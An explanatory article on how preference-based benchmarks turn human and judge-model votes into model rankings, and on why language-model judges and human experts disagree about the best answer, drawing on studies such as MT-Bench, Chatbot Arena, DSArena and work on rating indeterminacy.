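# Disagreement over the "best" answer between language models and human experts, and the reliability of preference-based benchmarks

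## How preference labels become a ranking of models

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare AI systems. Where the questions have known answers, as in arithmetic or a multiple-choice exam, researchers check each response against a key. No key exists for a travel article, a summary of recent research or a plan for a small business, because many different answers could be good. Benchmarks for such work use preference labels instead, and are called preference-based benchmarks. A preference label records that a rater judged one answer better than another, or gave it a higher score. The rater may be a member of the public, an expert in the subject, or a language model, which is then called a judge model.

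### From one prompt to a published score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that researchers still use. One item asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Two models answer, and a rater sees both answers without the models' names. The rater is told to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better", considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The instruction doesn't weight these criteria, so a rater who cares most about accuracy and one who cares most about creativity can both follow it and choose different answers. The rater picks A, B or a tie, and that choice is the label. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it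 wins, and sorting models by win rate gives a ranking.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors write their own prompts, read answers from two anonymous models and then vote. A visitor can choose either answer, call the pair a tie, or mark both as bad. The site gives no list of criteria, so each visitor decides what makes an answer better. It had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), more than 3 million by spring 2025.

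*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is among the slower and more expensive benchmarks. Professionals from 44 occupations compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own field, some by models and some by a human professional, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. A model's published score is the share of its work that graders found as good as the human's or better. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, scored 47.6%.

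### Ranking writers and ranking judges

All of these benchmarks rank models as writers: a model does well if raters like its answers. Another kind ranks models as judges. Here the model writes nothing for the rater to enjoy. It reads two existing answers and gives a verdict, and it scores a point when the verdict matches the human label that the benchmark treats as correct, the reference label. (Some versions use scores in place of choices, such as LMCA, a test of judging conceptual arguments that Epoch AI reports as a correlation with expert ratings.)

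*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 20,000 votes from researchers on answers to questions about the scientific literature. These votes are used to rank the 47 models that wrote the answers. The same votes serve as reference labels for SciArena-Eval, which tests how often a model acting as a judge picks the answer the researchers preferred. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, did so 65.1% of the time.

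Random label errors affect a ranking of models differently from a test of judges. Suppose a model gives the better answer on 70% of prompts, and a random tenth of the labels are wrong. Its measured win rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. Every other model's win rate shrinks towards 50% by the same rule, so the ranking stays the same, and more votes make up for the smaller gaps between models. When the same labels are used to test judges, a judge that always picks the better answer can expect to score 90%, and one that picks it 80% of the time can expect to score 74%. Labelling ten times as many items in the same way would not raise either expected score.

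That arithmetic covers only random errors. If raters share a bias toward long answers, for example, wordy models rise on the leaderboard of writers no matter how many votes are collected. On the leaderboard of judges, a model with the same bias can beat a model without it.

### Comparing two answers or scoring one

The labels so far are pairwise. An absolute rating scores one answer on its own, for example from 1 to 10. MT-Bench also has an absolute version, in which GPT-4 scores each turn and the published figure is the mean of 160 scores. Absolute ratings require fewer judgments when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows from 15 for six models to 1,225 for 50. However, one person can give a 7 to an answer that another would give a 5. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes for Chatbot Arena because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard.

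*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings using both pairwise choices and ratings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for pairwise choices and 0.697 for ratings. The experts had made far more comparisons than ratings, but pairwise choices still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. However, pairwise choices gave no fixed scale, so they put the paintings in order without showing whether the top one was excellent or just the least bad.

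Voters' absolute standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes for "both are bad", which is an absolute verdict, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the mean share was 17.1%. The rise appeared even when the same voter judged the same pair again. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The meaning of "bad" therefore changed between 2023 and 2024, while "A is better" seems to have kept its meaning.

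### The Bradley–Terry model

A plain win rate depends on the opponents a model happened to meet. Chatbot Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every model one strength score. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give 50%, and only the difference matters. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

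Suppose there are only two models, and A wins 60 votes, B wins 20, and 20 are ties. A tie usually counts as half a win for each model, so the tally is 70 to 30. The formula fits this tally exactly when the difference in strength, a − b, is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or 0.85. Leaderboards usually publish strengths on the scale of Elo, the chess rating system. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts a strength to this scale by multiplying it by about 174 and adding 1500, which puts A 147 points above B.

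With only two models, the estimated strengths restate the vote tally, but with a third they can also predict the result between models that have never met. If A beats B in 70% of their votes and B beats C in 60% of theirs, the predicted odds of A beating C are 70/30 times 60/40, or 3.5 to 1, which is a 78% chance. Chiang and colleagues then put a margin of error around each strength. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank.

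All this assumes that raters share one scale of quality. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that ranking methods of this kind typically treat raters as alike. A 70–30 result for model A over model B could arise because every rater chooses A 70% of the time, or because 70% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. The fitted strengths are the same in both cases. In the second, however, B is the better model for 30% of raters, and a different mix of raters would give a different score.

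Some extensions loosen the assumption a little. *am-ELO* (2025) estimates each rater's ability as well as each model's strength, and flags raters who tend to prefer the weaker model as anomalous. But it still uses only one scale, so it treats a person with a settled but unusual idea of a good answer as a faulty rater.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on labels is to have two raters label the same items and count how often they match. This is raw agreement, and it can look impressive for bad reasons. Take two raters who each pick answer A 90% of the time. If they chose without reading anything, they would both pick A on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both pick B on another 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

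kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If the two raters agree on 85% of items, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or 0.17. On 200 items, both would choose A on 165, both would choose B on 5, and they would disagree on 30. The first rater would have picked B 20 times, and the second would have agreed on only 5 of those. If each rater had picked A half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

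Agreement can also remain high after correcting for chance. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, compared an automated grader with people on pass-or-fail criteria. About 69% of each side's verdicts were passes, so the two would agree 57.6% of the time by chance. Raw agreement was 96.2% and kappa was 0.911. However, the criteria were factual checks, such as whether a computed value was right, and three human raters were unanimous on 99.7% of them. Agreement is rarely that high on questions of taste.

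A comparison of raw agreement with kappa should use the same items for both. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and raw agreement of 85%. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out items that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With three labels in roughly equal use, chance agreement is about a third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.77.

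Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation also appear often. Alpha extends the idea of kappa to any number of raters and to ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers and how much from the raters.

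### The 2023 result that made judge models respectable

Human raters are slow and cost money, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace them. Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and an inconsistent verdict counted as a tie. These are the results for the first turn of each conversation:

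| Who is compared | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two different people | 63% | 81% |
| The human majority and a person | 81% | 90% |

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and concluded that a strong judge model was a scalable way to approximate human preferences. This argument has been standard since. In September 2026, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* defended its judge models by noting that their kappa with experts fell within the range of kappas between experts.

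The comparison favors the judge, as Zheng and colleagues pointed out. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is a third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that reliably sides with the majority will therefore score above the human figure without being any better than a typical person in that majority. The last row of the table gives the upper limit for such a judge, and GPT-4 fell short of it. That limit is set high because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

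*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a fairer test of AI judges by comparing each human rater with the median of the others, much as a judge is compared with the pooled human label. On one task, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a code change. GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75, which was higher than the 0.69 among the people but lower than the 0.78 for a held-out person. Across three software benchmarks, the best judge from each original study fell below this matched human baseline in all nine comparisons, sometimes narrowly. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement, though two methods that combine several AI ratings were statistically level with people at judging code readability.

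The 85% agreement figure also covers only the clearer cases. It excludes ties, which made up about a third of the comparisons and included those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. The six models also differed widely in ability, and agreement was nearer 70% for closely matched pairs, which decide the order of a leaderboard. The human baseline, how often people agree with each other, can also shift. When Chiang and colleagues asked two graduate students to fact-check answers from GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, the students agreed with each other on 89.8% of comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 81.0% and 78.5%. In a second set, which paired GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 agreed with the students almost as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement also depends on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that three judge models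 agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts.

A judge model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still affect a ranking differently. If people disagree haphazardly, their differences average out over thousands of votes, but a judge model that consistently differs from people in the same direction will shift the scores. *JudgeArena* (2026) replaced human votes with a judge model's verdicts for 20 models, and the resulting ratings were off by 54 Elo points on average. A gap of that size between two models means the higher-rated one is expected to win 58% of votes, which is more than enough to separate neighbours on a crowded leaderboard.

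An agreement rate also doesn't show who was right when a model judge and a person disagreed. Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's reasoning in cases where they had disagreed with it. People called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the votes they were willing to change were presumably mistakes. But people saw an argument for only one side, and no comparison group read equally fluent arguments for the wrong answer, so it is hard to tell whether the reasoning helped people correct mistakes or just persuaded them.

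## What people and language models reward when asked for the best answer

To see why people and judge models choose differently, researchers can measure features of the answers, such as length or number of charts, and check which ones correlate with each group's choices.

### Charts and checks in data-analysis reports

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model preferences in data analysis. Visitors to its website upload a dataset and a request, and two anonymous models each write a full report. The visitor must then pick the better report, even if both seem acceptable. In four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on reports by 12 models. The reports averaged 13 pages. Sun and colleagues then had three judge models choose between the reports in 500 of the same pairs.

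GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human vote on 66.2% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6%. The best judge on SciArena did about as well. With two options in random positions, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is roughly 0.33. Only one person voted on each pair, so the study could not measure how often people agreed with each other.

The table shows how often people and judges chose the report with each feature. It excludes pairs where the two reports tied on that feature. A tool call is a step in which the model runs code or uses other software.

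| Feature | People, 500 pairs | Three judges (mean), 500 pairs | People, all 2,038 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | 50.4% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | 64.1% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | 67.2% |

In the 500 pairs, people and the judges leaned the same way on every feature but gave the features different weights. People favoured figures and pages more than the judges did, and the judges favoured tool calls and files more.

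Across all the votes (last column), people chose the report with more figures only 57.2% of the time, almost exactly the judges' rate in the smaller sample. People's rate in a random sample of 500 would rarely differ this much from their rate across all the votes, and Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference. The gaps between people and judges are real for those 500 pairs, since both saw the same reports, but they may not hold across the site.

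The evidence that figures matter to people at all is stronger. Sun and colleagues fitted a regression to all 2,038 votes, controlling for which models were competing and eight other features. A one-standard-deviation advantage in the number of figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 63%. Tables had a similar effect. The number of pages and words had no clear effect of its own, so people were probably rewarding the figures rather than the report's length.

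Visitors could also tick reasons for their vote. Of those who did, 60.9% chose "more complete", 48.5% "more accurate" and 31.8% "better charts". The judges' written explanations focused more on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

The contrast was sharper in 37 pairs where the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Pro each chose the more correct report in 78.4% of these pairs, compared with 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 40.5% for people. One pair covered a survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event such as a relapse to happen. The user chose the report with stronger charts, and all three judges chose the other. Two of them credited it for how it handled cases where the event had not happened when observation stopped, and for not treating a non-significant difference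 as proof that two groups were the same.

The 40.5% figure doesn't show that attractive charts mislead people, because it represents 15 of 37 pairs, which is too few to distinguish from a coin toss. The judges also decided which report was more correct, so their choices partly repeat their own verdicts. The users knew why they wanted the analysis, while the judges had only the written request and the files. A clear chart may have told a user what they needed to know, even if the other report's statistics were more careful.

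The judges' rankings of the 12 models matched the human ranking only loosely. Sun and colleagues fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to the human votes on the 500 pairs and one to each judge's votes. Spearman's correlation with the human ranking, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.538 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of this mismatch is due to chance, because 500 votes give each model only about 83 comparisons. A second batch of human votes wouldn't reproduce the first ranking exactly either.

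### Legal advice and short stories

People and language models acting as judges don't always prefer the same answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) automatically identified features that distinguish answers and estimated how each one affects an answer's chance of winning. On legal questions, Reddit users tended to reward answers that pointed them to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured those answers. This may be because people with legal problems want to know where to get help, while a model comparing two texts counts a referral as an incomplete answer.

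For fiction, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, with stories by other models. People favoured the reasoning models in 58.0% of votes, though individual readers varied widely. Five versions of an AI judge favoured them in 87.4% to 98.8% of the comparisons where the judge picked a winner. This wider margin doesn't prove that the judge has a different standard, because if most readers slightly prefer one story in each pair, a judge that always applied the average reader's preference would pick that story every time. But the judge's scores also correlated with a wider range of surface features than people's preferences did. Across 120 stories, those with shorter sentences tended to score higher for engagement (a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score).

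People also reward qualities they were not asked to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that people overrate the factual accuracy of assertive answers and prefer answers that agree with them, and that judge models share several such biases. Models also differ in what they reward. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of the four judge models preferred longer responses, but the fourth, Skywork, did not.

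### Programmers' preferences about code

A data-analysis report can contain mistakes, so some of the disagreement on DSArena may come from raters who missed them. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, tried to remove this problem by using 2,944 pairs of Python programs in which both programs solve the same task. The programs in each pair differ along one of four axes:

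- commenting, or how many lines explain the code to a reader
- modularity, or how far the code is split into separate functions
- complexity, or how fast the time and memory it needs grow with the size of the input
- readability, or how easy the code is to understand

The researchers recruited 73 people with software engineering experience and asked which of two programs they would choose in their daily work. Answers ran from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral midpoint. Three experts rated each pair, and they often disagreed. For a short program that generates Fibonacci numbers, one expert gave a 5, strongly preferring the heavily commented version, and two gave a 1.

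Mokhova and colleagues then put the same question to five models. The experts used the whole scale, while most models mainly chose its ends. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which the study labels GPT-5. The researchers compared each model's distribution of ratings with the experts' using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. GPT-5 mini scored 0.12, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.28, and the other three scored from 0.39 to 0.72.

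A model can match the experts' overall distribution of ratings and still disagree with them on individual pairs. If experts strongly prefer A on half the pairs and B on the other half, a model that strongly prefers the opposite answer on every pair has the same distribution. GPT-5 mini had this problem to some extent. Its ratings were on average 1.85 points from the mean of the three experts, one of the largest distances among the five models, while Claude's were 1.49 points away.

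Mokhova and colleagues compare these figures with an average distance of 1.74 between two experts. That comparison favors the models, because it measures them against a pooled rating and the experts against each other. A matched baseline would measure one expert against the mean of the other two, and the published figure implies that this distance is between 1.31 and 1.74. Claude therefore falls within the human range, and GPT-5 mini is a little outside it.

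A model that gives a 0 where an expert gives a 1 agrees with the expert about which program is better, so extreme scores alone don't show that it has a different standard. In one of the published examples, GPT-5 mini compared two sorting programs and gave a 0, strongly preferring bubble sort, a simple method, to merge sort, which is normally much faster on long lists. Mokhova and colleagues use this to illustrate the model's brittle reasoning, but two of the three experts also preferred bubble sort, each giving a 1. The model's explanation was that this merge sort was badly written because it repeatedly removed the first item of a list, which is slow in Python. That criticism is fair, although it doesn't make bubble sort a good choice for long lists.

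Another test gives a more basic reason to doubt that the models' ratings express a settled preference. The researchers asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between the matching programs. GPT-5 mini's two choices matched only 25% of the time, so it usually chose the program whose description it had rejected. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it kept the same choice 63% of the time. Qwen3-8B never kept its choice, because it picked the same letter whatever the letter stood for. The experts had to show that they could recognise these features in code, but they didn't take the same consistency test, so nobody knows whether they would have done better.

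### Discretion when principles conflict

A rater often has to decide which quality matters more. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom "discretion", a term from law, where judges weigh conflicting principles. In their example, someone tells a chatbot they are tired and struggling to concentrate. One answer mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour and tells them to see a doctor now. Another tells them to relax and get enough sleep. Two raters can understand both answers correctly and still choose differently, because one puts referral to experts first and the other puts reducing anxiety first.

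To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and two public datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of chatbot answers, mostly with safety in mind. GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured, if any. There were three possible results:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other.
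- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other, so the rater has to choose between them.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer, so the principles give the rater no guidance.

Conflicts made up 15–20% of the pairs. For each pair of principles, the researchers counted how often a rater sided with one over the other when the two conflicted. They turned these counts into a priority score for each principle, much as the Bradley–Terry model turns wins into strengths. They then compared people's priorities with each model's by calculating the share of principle pairs ranked in opposite order. Identical rankings give 0%, and unrelated rankings give about 50%.

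In the first dataset, from Anthropic, the figure was 35.1% for GPT-4o, 36.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's priorities were therefore about as close to people's as a random order. People gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. The three models tended to rank supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top.

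The models came closer to people in the second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where their priorities differed from people's by 25.1% for GPT-4o, 22.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3. People labeled separately which answer in this dataset was better overall and which was safer, and the priorities behind those two sets of labels differed by 32.1%. Changing the question from "better" to "safer" therefore changed the priorities behind the labels more than replacing people with any of the three models did.

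People also chose against the consensus in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Some may have been careless, but raters could also have had good reasons outside the 21 principles, or GPT-4o could have misjudged which answer a principle favoured. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this shows only that its choices agreed with its own earlier judgements.

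### Questions with no agreed answer

Sometimes the best verdict is that neither side wins. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that tend to divide people, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, unsolved scientific questions and matters of taste. They tested five models, now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When writing answers, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, they compared two short arguments, one for each side, and could declare a tie.

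The same model was usually far more neutral as a writer than as a judge. On questions of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, GPT-4o called 97% debatable as a writer but declared a tie on 22% as a judge. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rates were 85% as a writer and 6% as a judge. On unsolved questions, such as whether there are parallel universes, GPT-4o's rates were 80% and 2%.

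Much of the judge's decisiveness probably came from the quality of the arguments rather than from a hidden opinion, though Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the writers' neutrality may be a facade. The judge's task was to assess qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and one argument can be better than another even when the question has no answer. When the researchers replaced the arguments with a bare "yes" and "no" and had GPT-4o score each one separately, it gave both sides the same low score on 92% of the taste questions. With full arguments, it gave equal scores on only 19%.

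GPT-4o was also neutral more often when researchers offered "debatable" as an option. On questions where web pages give conflicting evidence, it was neutral 85% of the time with that option and 31% of the time when it answered freely.

Radharapu and colleagues had records of how people had answered some of the questions. Judges that compared the two sides directly were more one-sided than these people were as a group. However, the people had answered the questions themselves rather than judging pairs of arguments. People might also pick a winner if shown two arguments and asked which was better.

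### Naming the reader

Raters also disagree because they have different readers in mind. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, tested this by giving judge models descriptions of four imaginary users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. The judges compared answers to 100 short Python exercises from each of two benchmarks. If only one answer passed the exercise's tests, it won automatically. Otherwise, the judges compared the answers on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's workflow, which the researchers weighted by the user's priorities.

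The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, on one of the benchmarks. For the second column, the researchers also rewrote the exercise to suit the user. For the last column, they reworded it without adding anything about the user.

| Imaginary user | Original exercise | Rewritten for the user | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
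| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

With the original exercises, the judges compared the same answers for all four users, and changing only the description of the user moved GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 91%. Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers focused on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code at length. When the exercise itself reflected the beginner's needs, GPT-5.1 won most of the comparisons, presumably because it explained more. The effect was smaller between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, where the larger model won 54% of the original comparisons for the beginner and 38% for the advanced developer.

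It is less certain whether real beginners would make the same choices as the judges. Six graduate students repeated 32 of the comparisons with the same descriptions of the users. On the original exercises, they agreed with the judges 89% of the time, but the researchers had picked shorter answers and cases where at least two judges agreed. On the rewritten exercises, agreement was lower and the results were inconclusive. The study therefore clearly shows that naming a reader changes a judge model's choice, but not that the change matches what that reader would want.

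Most preference-based benchmarks, including MT-Bench, don't specify who the answer is for, so each rater has to imagine a reader. On DSArena, the human rater was the user, and the judges had to guess what that person needed.

### Do models share the expert's standard but apply it badly?

A simpler explanation for some of these differences might be that a model judges answers by the same standard as a human expert but makes more mistakes in applying it, for example by rating fluent writing as well reasoned. If so, better models should agree with the expert more, and a little training should correct many of the errors.

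*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) introduced LMCA, a set of 951 critiques of argumentative texts with ratings by a human expert. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers used LMCA to train and test an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B. They asked the model to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For example, a 60% probability on 7 and 40% on 8 gave a rating of 7.4. They then trained the model to put more probability on the expert's rating and nearby ratings, and tested it on critiques it hadn't seen.

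The test set had 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the model gave a rating of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the 58 written by language models and 10% of the 42 written by people. After training, it rated none of the 100 that high. Across five different splits of the data into training and test sets, training closed about half the gap in ranking error between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model.

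Training for longer reduced the model's ranking error further. On one of the five divisions, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data. In a follow-up with twelve passes, it fell to 0.053, even with only 262 training critiques instead of 343. The improvement also held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised particular phrases. It may still have learned to spot other superficial signs of a bad critique that remain after rewording.

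These results give some support to the simpler explanation. Training on only a few hundred ratings brought the model much closer to the expert, which suggests that it could already detect many of the differences the expert cared about. Opus 4.8, which the researchers did not train on these ratings, was also closer to the expert than the untrained Qwen model was. If stronger models tend to agree with the expert more, some of the weaker model's disagreement was probably error.

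The gap between 29% and 10% is weaker evidence that AI-written prose misled the model. It comes from about 17 critiques in one group and four in the other. Judge models had also filtered the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset, so the bad ones that remained were more likely to be of a kind that judge models overrate.

A bigger problem is that the same expert's ratings served as both the training target and the test. Suppose the expert was too harsh on critiques that attack a text's premises and too generous to those that attack its logic. A model that learned this habit would score better on the test and appear to have become a better judge of arguments. The experiment shows that a model can learn one expert's standard, whether or not that standard is right. Buyl and colleagues similarly found that after reward models were trained to predict the preference labels in each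 dataset, the models' priorities differed from people's by only 14% to 21%. This result doesn't show that people's priorities are correct.

The simpler explanation also fits some of the other studies poorly. The judges in the study by Itzhak and colleagues preferred one answer for a beginner and the other for an advanced developer, and neither choice was necessarily a mistake. If people and models share correctness as their standard, the people on DSArena seem to have applied it badly, not the judges.

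A useful next experiment would be to train the same model separately on ratings from two experts who disagree. If it learned both sets equally quickly, the speed of learning would not be evidence that the model already shared the first expert's standard.

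## How to separate genuine differences of judgement from noise

Two experts may choose different answers because they want different things from an answer, because one misread the question, or because one found both answers acceptable but the form required a choice. The labels look the same in each case, so researchers need more information from the raters to tell the causes apart.

### From a rater's view to a recorded vote

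Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, modelled the steps between what a rater thinks and what a benchmark records. They start from the response set, meaning every option that a rater would endorse after careful thought. In a choice between answers A and B, a rater's set may contain only A, only B or both. It contains both when either choice is reasonable, for instance because the instructions don't say whether accuracy matters more than brevity. The rater may make a mistake in reporting this set, and a forced choice then requires them to pick one option from it. For each item, the model is

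O = F(Eθ*)

The symbols are easiest to read from right to left:

- **θ\*** (theta star) gives the share of raters who hold each response set on reflection.
- **E** gives the chances of error. For each set a rater might hold, it lists how likely the rater is to report that set or a different one. Multiplying E by θ* gives the shares of reported sets.
- **F** gives the chance that a rater who reports a particular set will pick each option when forced.
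- **O** gives the share of raters who pick each option, which is usually all that a benchmark records.

Suppose that no rater makes an error, and that 20% accept only answer A, 20% accept only answer B and 60% accept both. Suppose also that four in five of those who accept both pick A when forced to choose.

| | Accept only A | Accept only B | Accept both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 20% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
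| Chance of picking A | 100% | 0% | 80% | |
| Votes for A | 20% | 0% | 48% | 68% |
| Votes for B | 0% | 20% | 12% | 32% |

Suppose raters choose between answers A and B. 60% find both acceptable, 20% accept only A, and 20% accept only B. If A wins by 68% to 32%, the whole gap comes from how the 60% picked. They may have mildly preferred A, or A may just have appeared first on the screen. Between two models, a 68–32 result is worth 131 Elo points. If raters had instead marked each answer as acceptable or not, A and B would have tied at 80%.

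The forced choice also makes the raters look more divided than they are. Two raters drawn at random would vote differently 43.5% of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32), but one would accept only A and the other only B just 8% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Errors shift the result further. If a quarter of the raters who accept only B misread the item and report only A, then 25% of raters report only A, 15% report only B and 60% report both, and A's share of the vote rises to 73%.

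The model assumes that a rater's errors depend only on the item and the set of answers the rater really finds acceptable, and that the final pick depends only on the item and the set the rater reports. Under these assumptions, careless and careful raters are equally accurate, and everyone who reports both answers to an item as acceptable has the same chance of picking A. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may not be so uniform. The equation still works within one rater pool, because E and F can be averages over the pool. The assumptions matter more when researchers estimate E and F from one pool, such as crowdworkers, and apply them to another, such as physicians.

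### Why one label per item can't separate the causes

Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced votes don't reveal raters' response sets, meaning the answers each rater would accept, even with unlimited raters who never make an error. The vote shares for A and B add up to 100%, so they provide only one independent number, but calculating the shares of the three response sets (only A, only B, or both) requires two. A 68–32 result could mean that 68% of raters accept only A and 32% accept only B. It could also mean that everyone accepts both and 68% happen to pick A, in which case the raters don't disagree. If raters can make errors, it could also mean that everyone prefers A and 32% chose B by mistake.

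The response sets can be recovered only if the task is "fully specified", meaning it has a separate option for every possible set. With two answers, the task must include a third option, "both are acceptable", and an instruction to use it whenever it applies.

Many benchmarks have even less to go on, because each item has a single label from a single rater. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrowed a model from psychology and survey research to show what such a label contains:

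label = true value + effect of the item + effect of the rater + effect of the situation

An ambiguous item can mislead every rater. A rater without medical training may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time they see it. A tired rater may get an easy question wrong one day and right the next. A single label can reflect any mix of these problems and a genuine difference of judgement, so no statistical method can separate them from that label without outside assumptions.

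Adding raters shows how much people vary, but a single label from each rater mixes their usual judgement with the effects of the occasion. Having the same raters label the same items again on another occasion separates the two. No number of human labels can separate the true value from an error that every rater makes, because both stay the same across raters and occasions. Detecting a shared error requires an outside check, such as running the code or looking up the fact.

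### How forced choices can select the wrong judge

Suppose a judge model in the example above finds both answers acceptable, as most of the raters do, but picks B. The majority label is A, so a benchmark would mark the judge wrong, even though 80% of the raters would have accepted B. The benchmark would mark another judge right for picking A, even if that judge considered B unacceptable.

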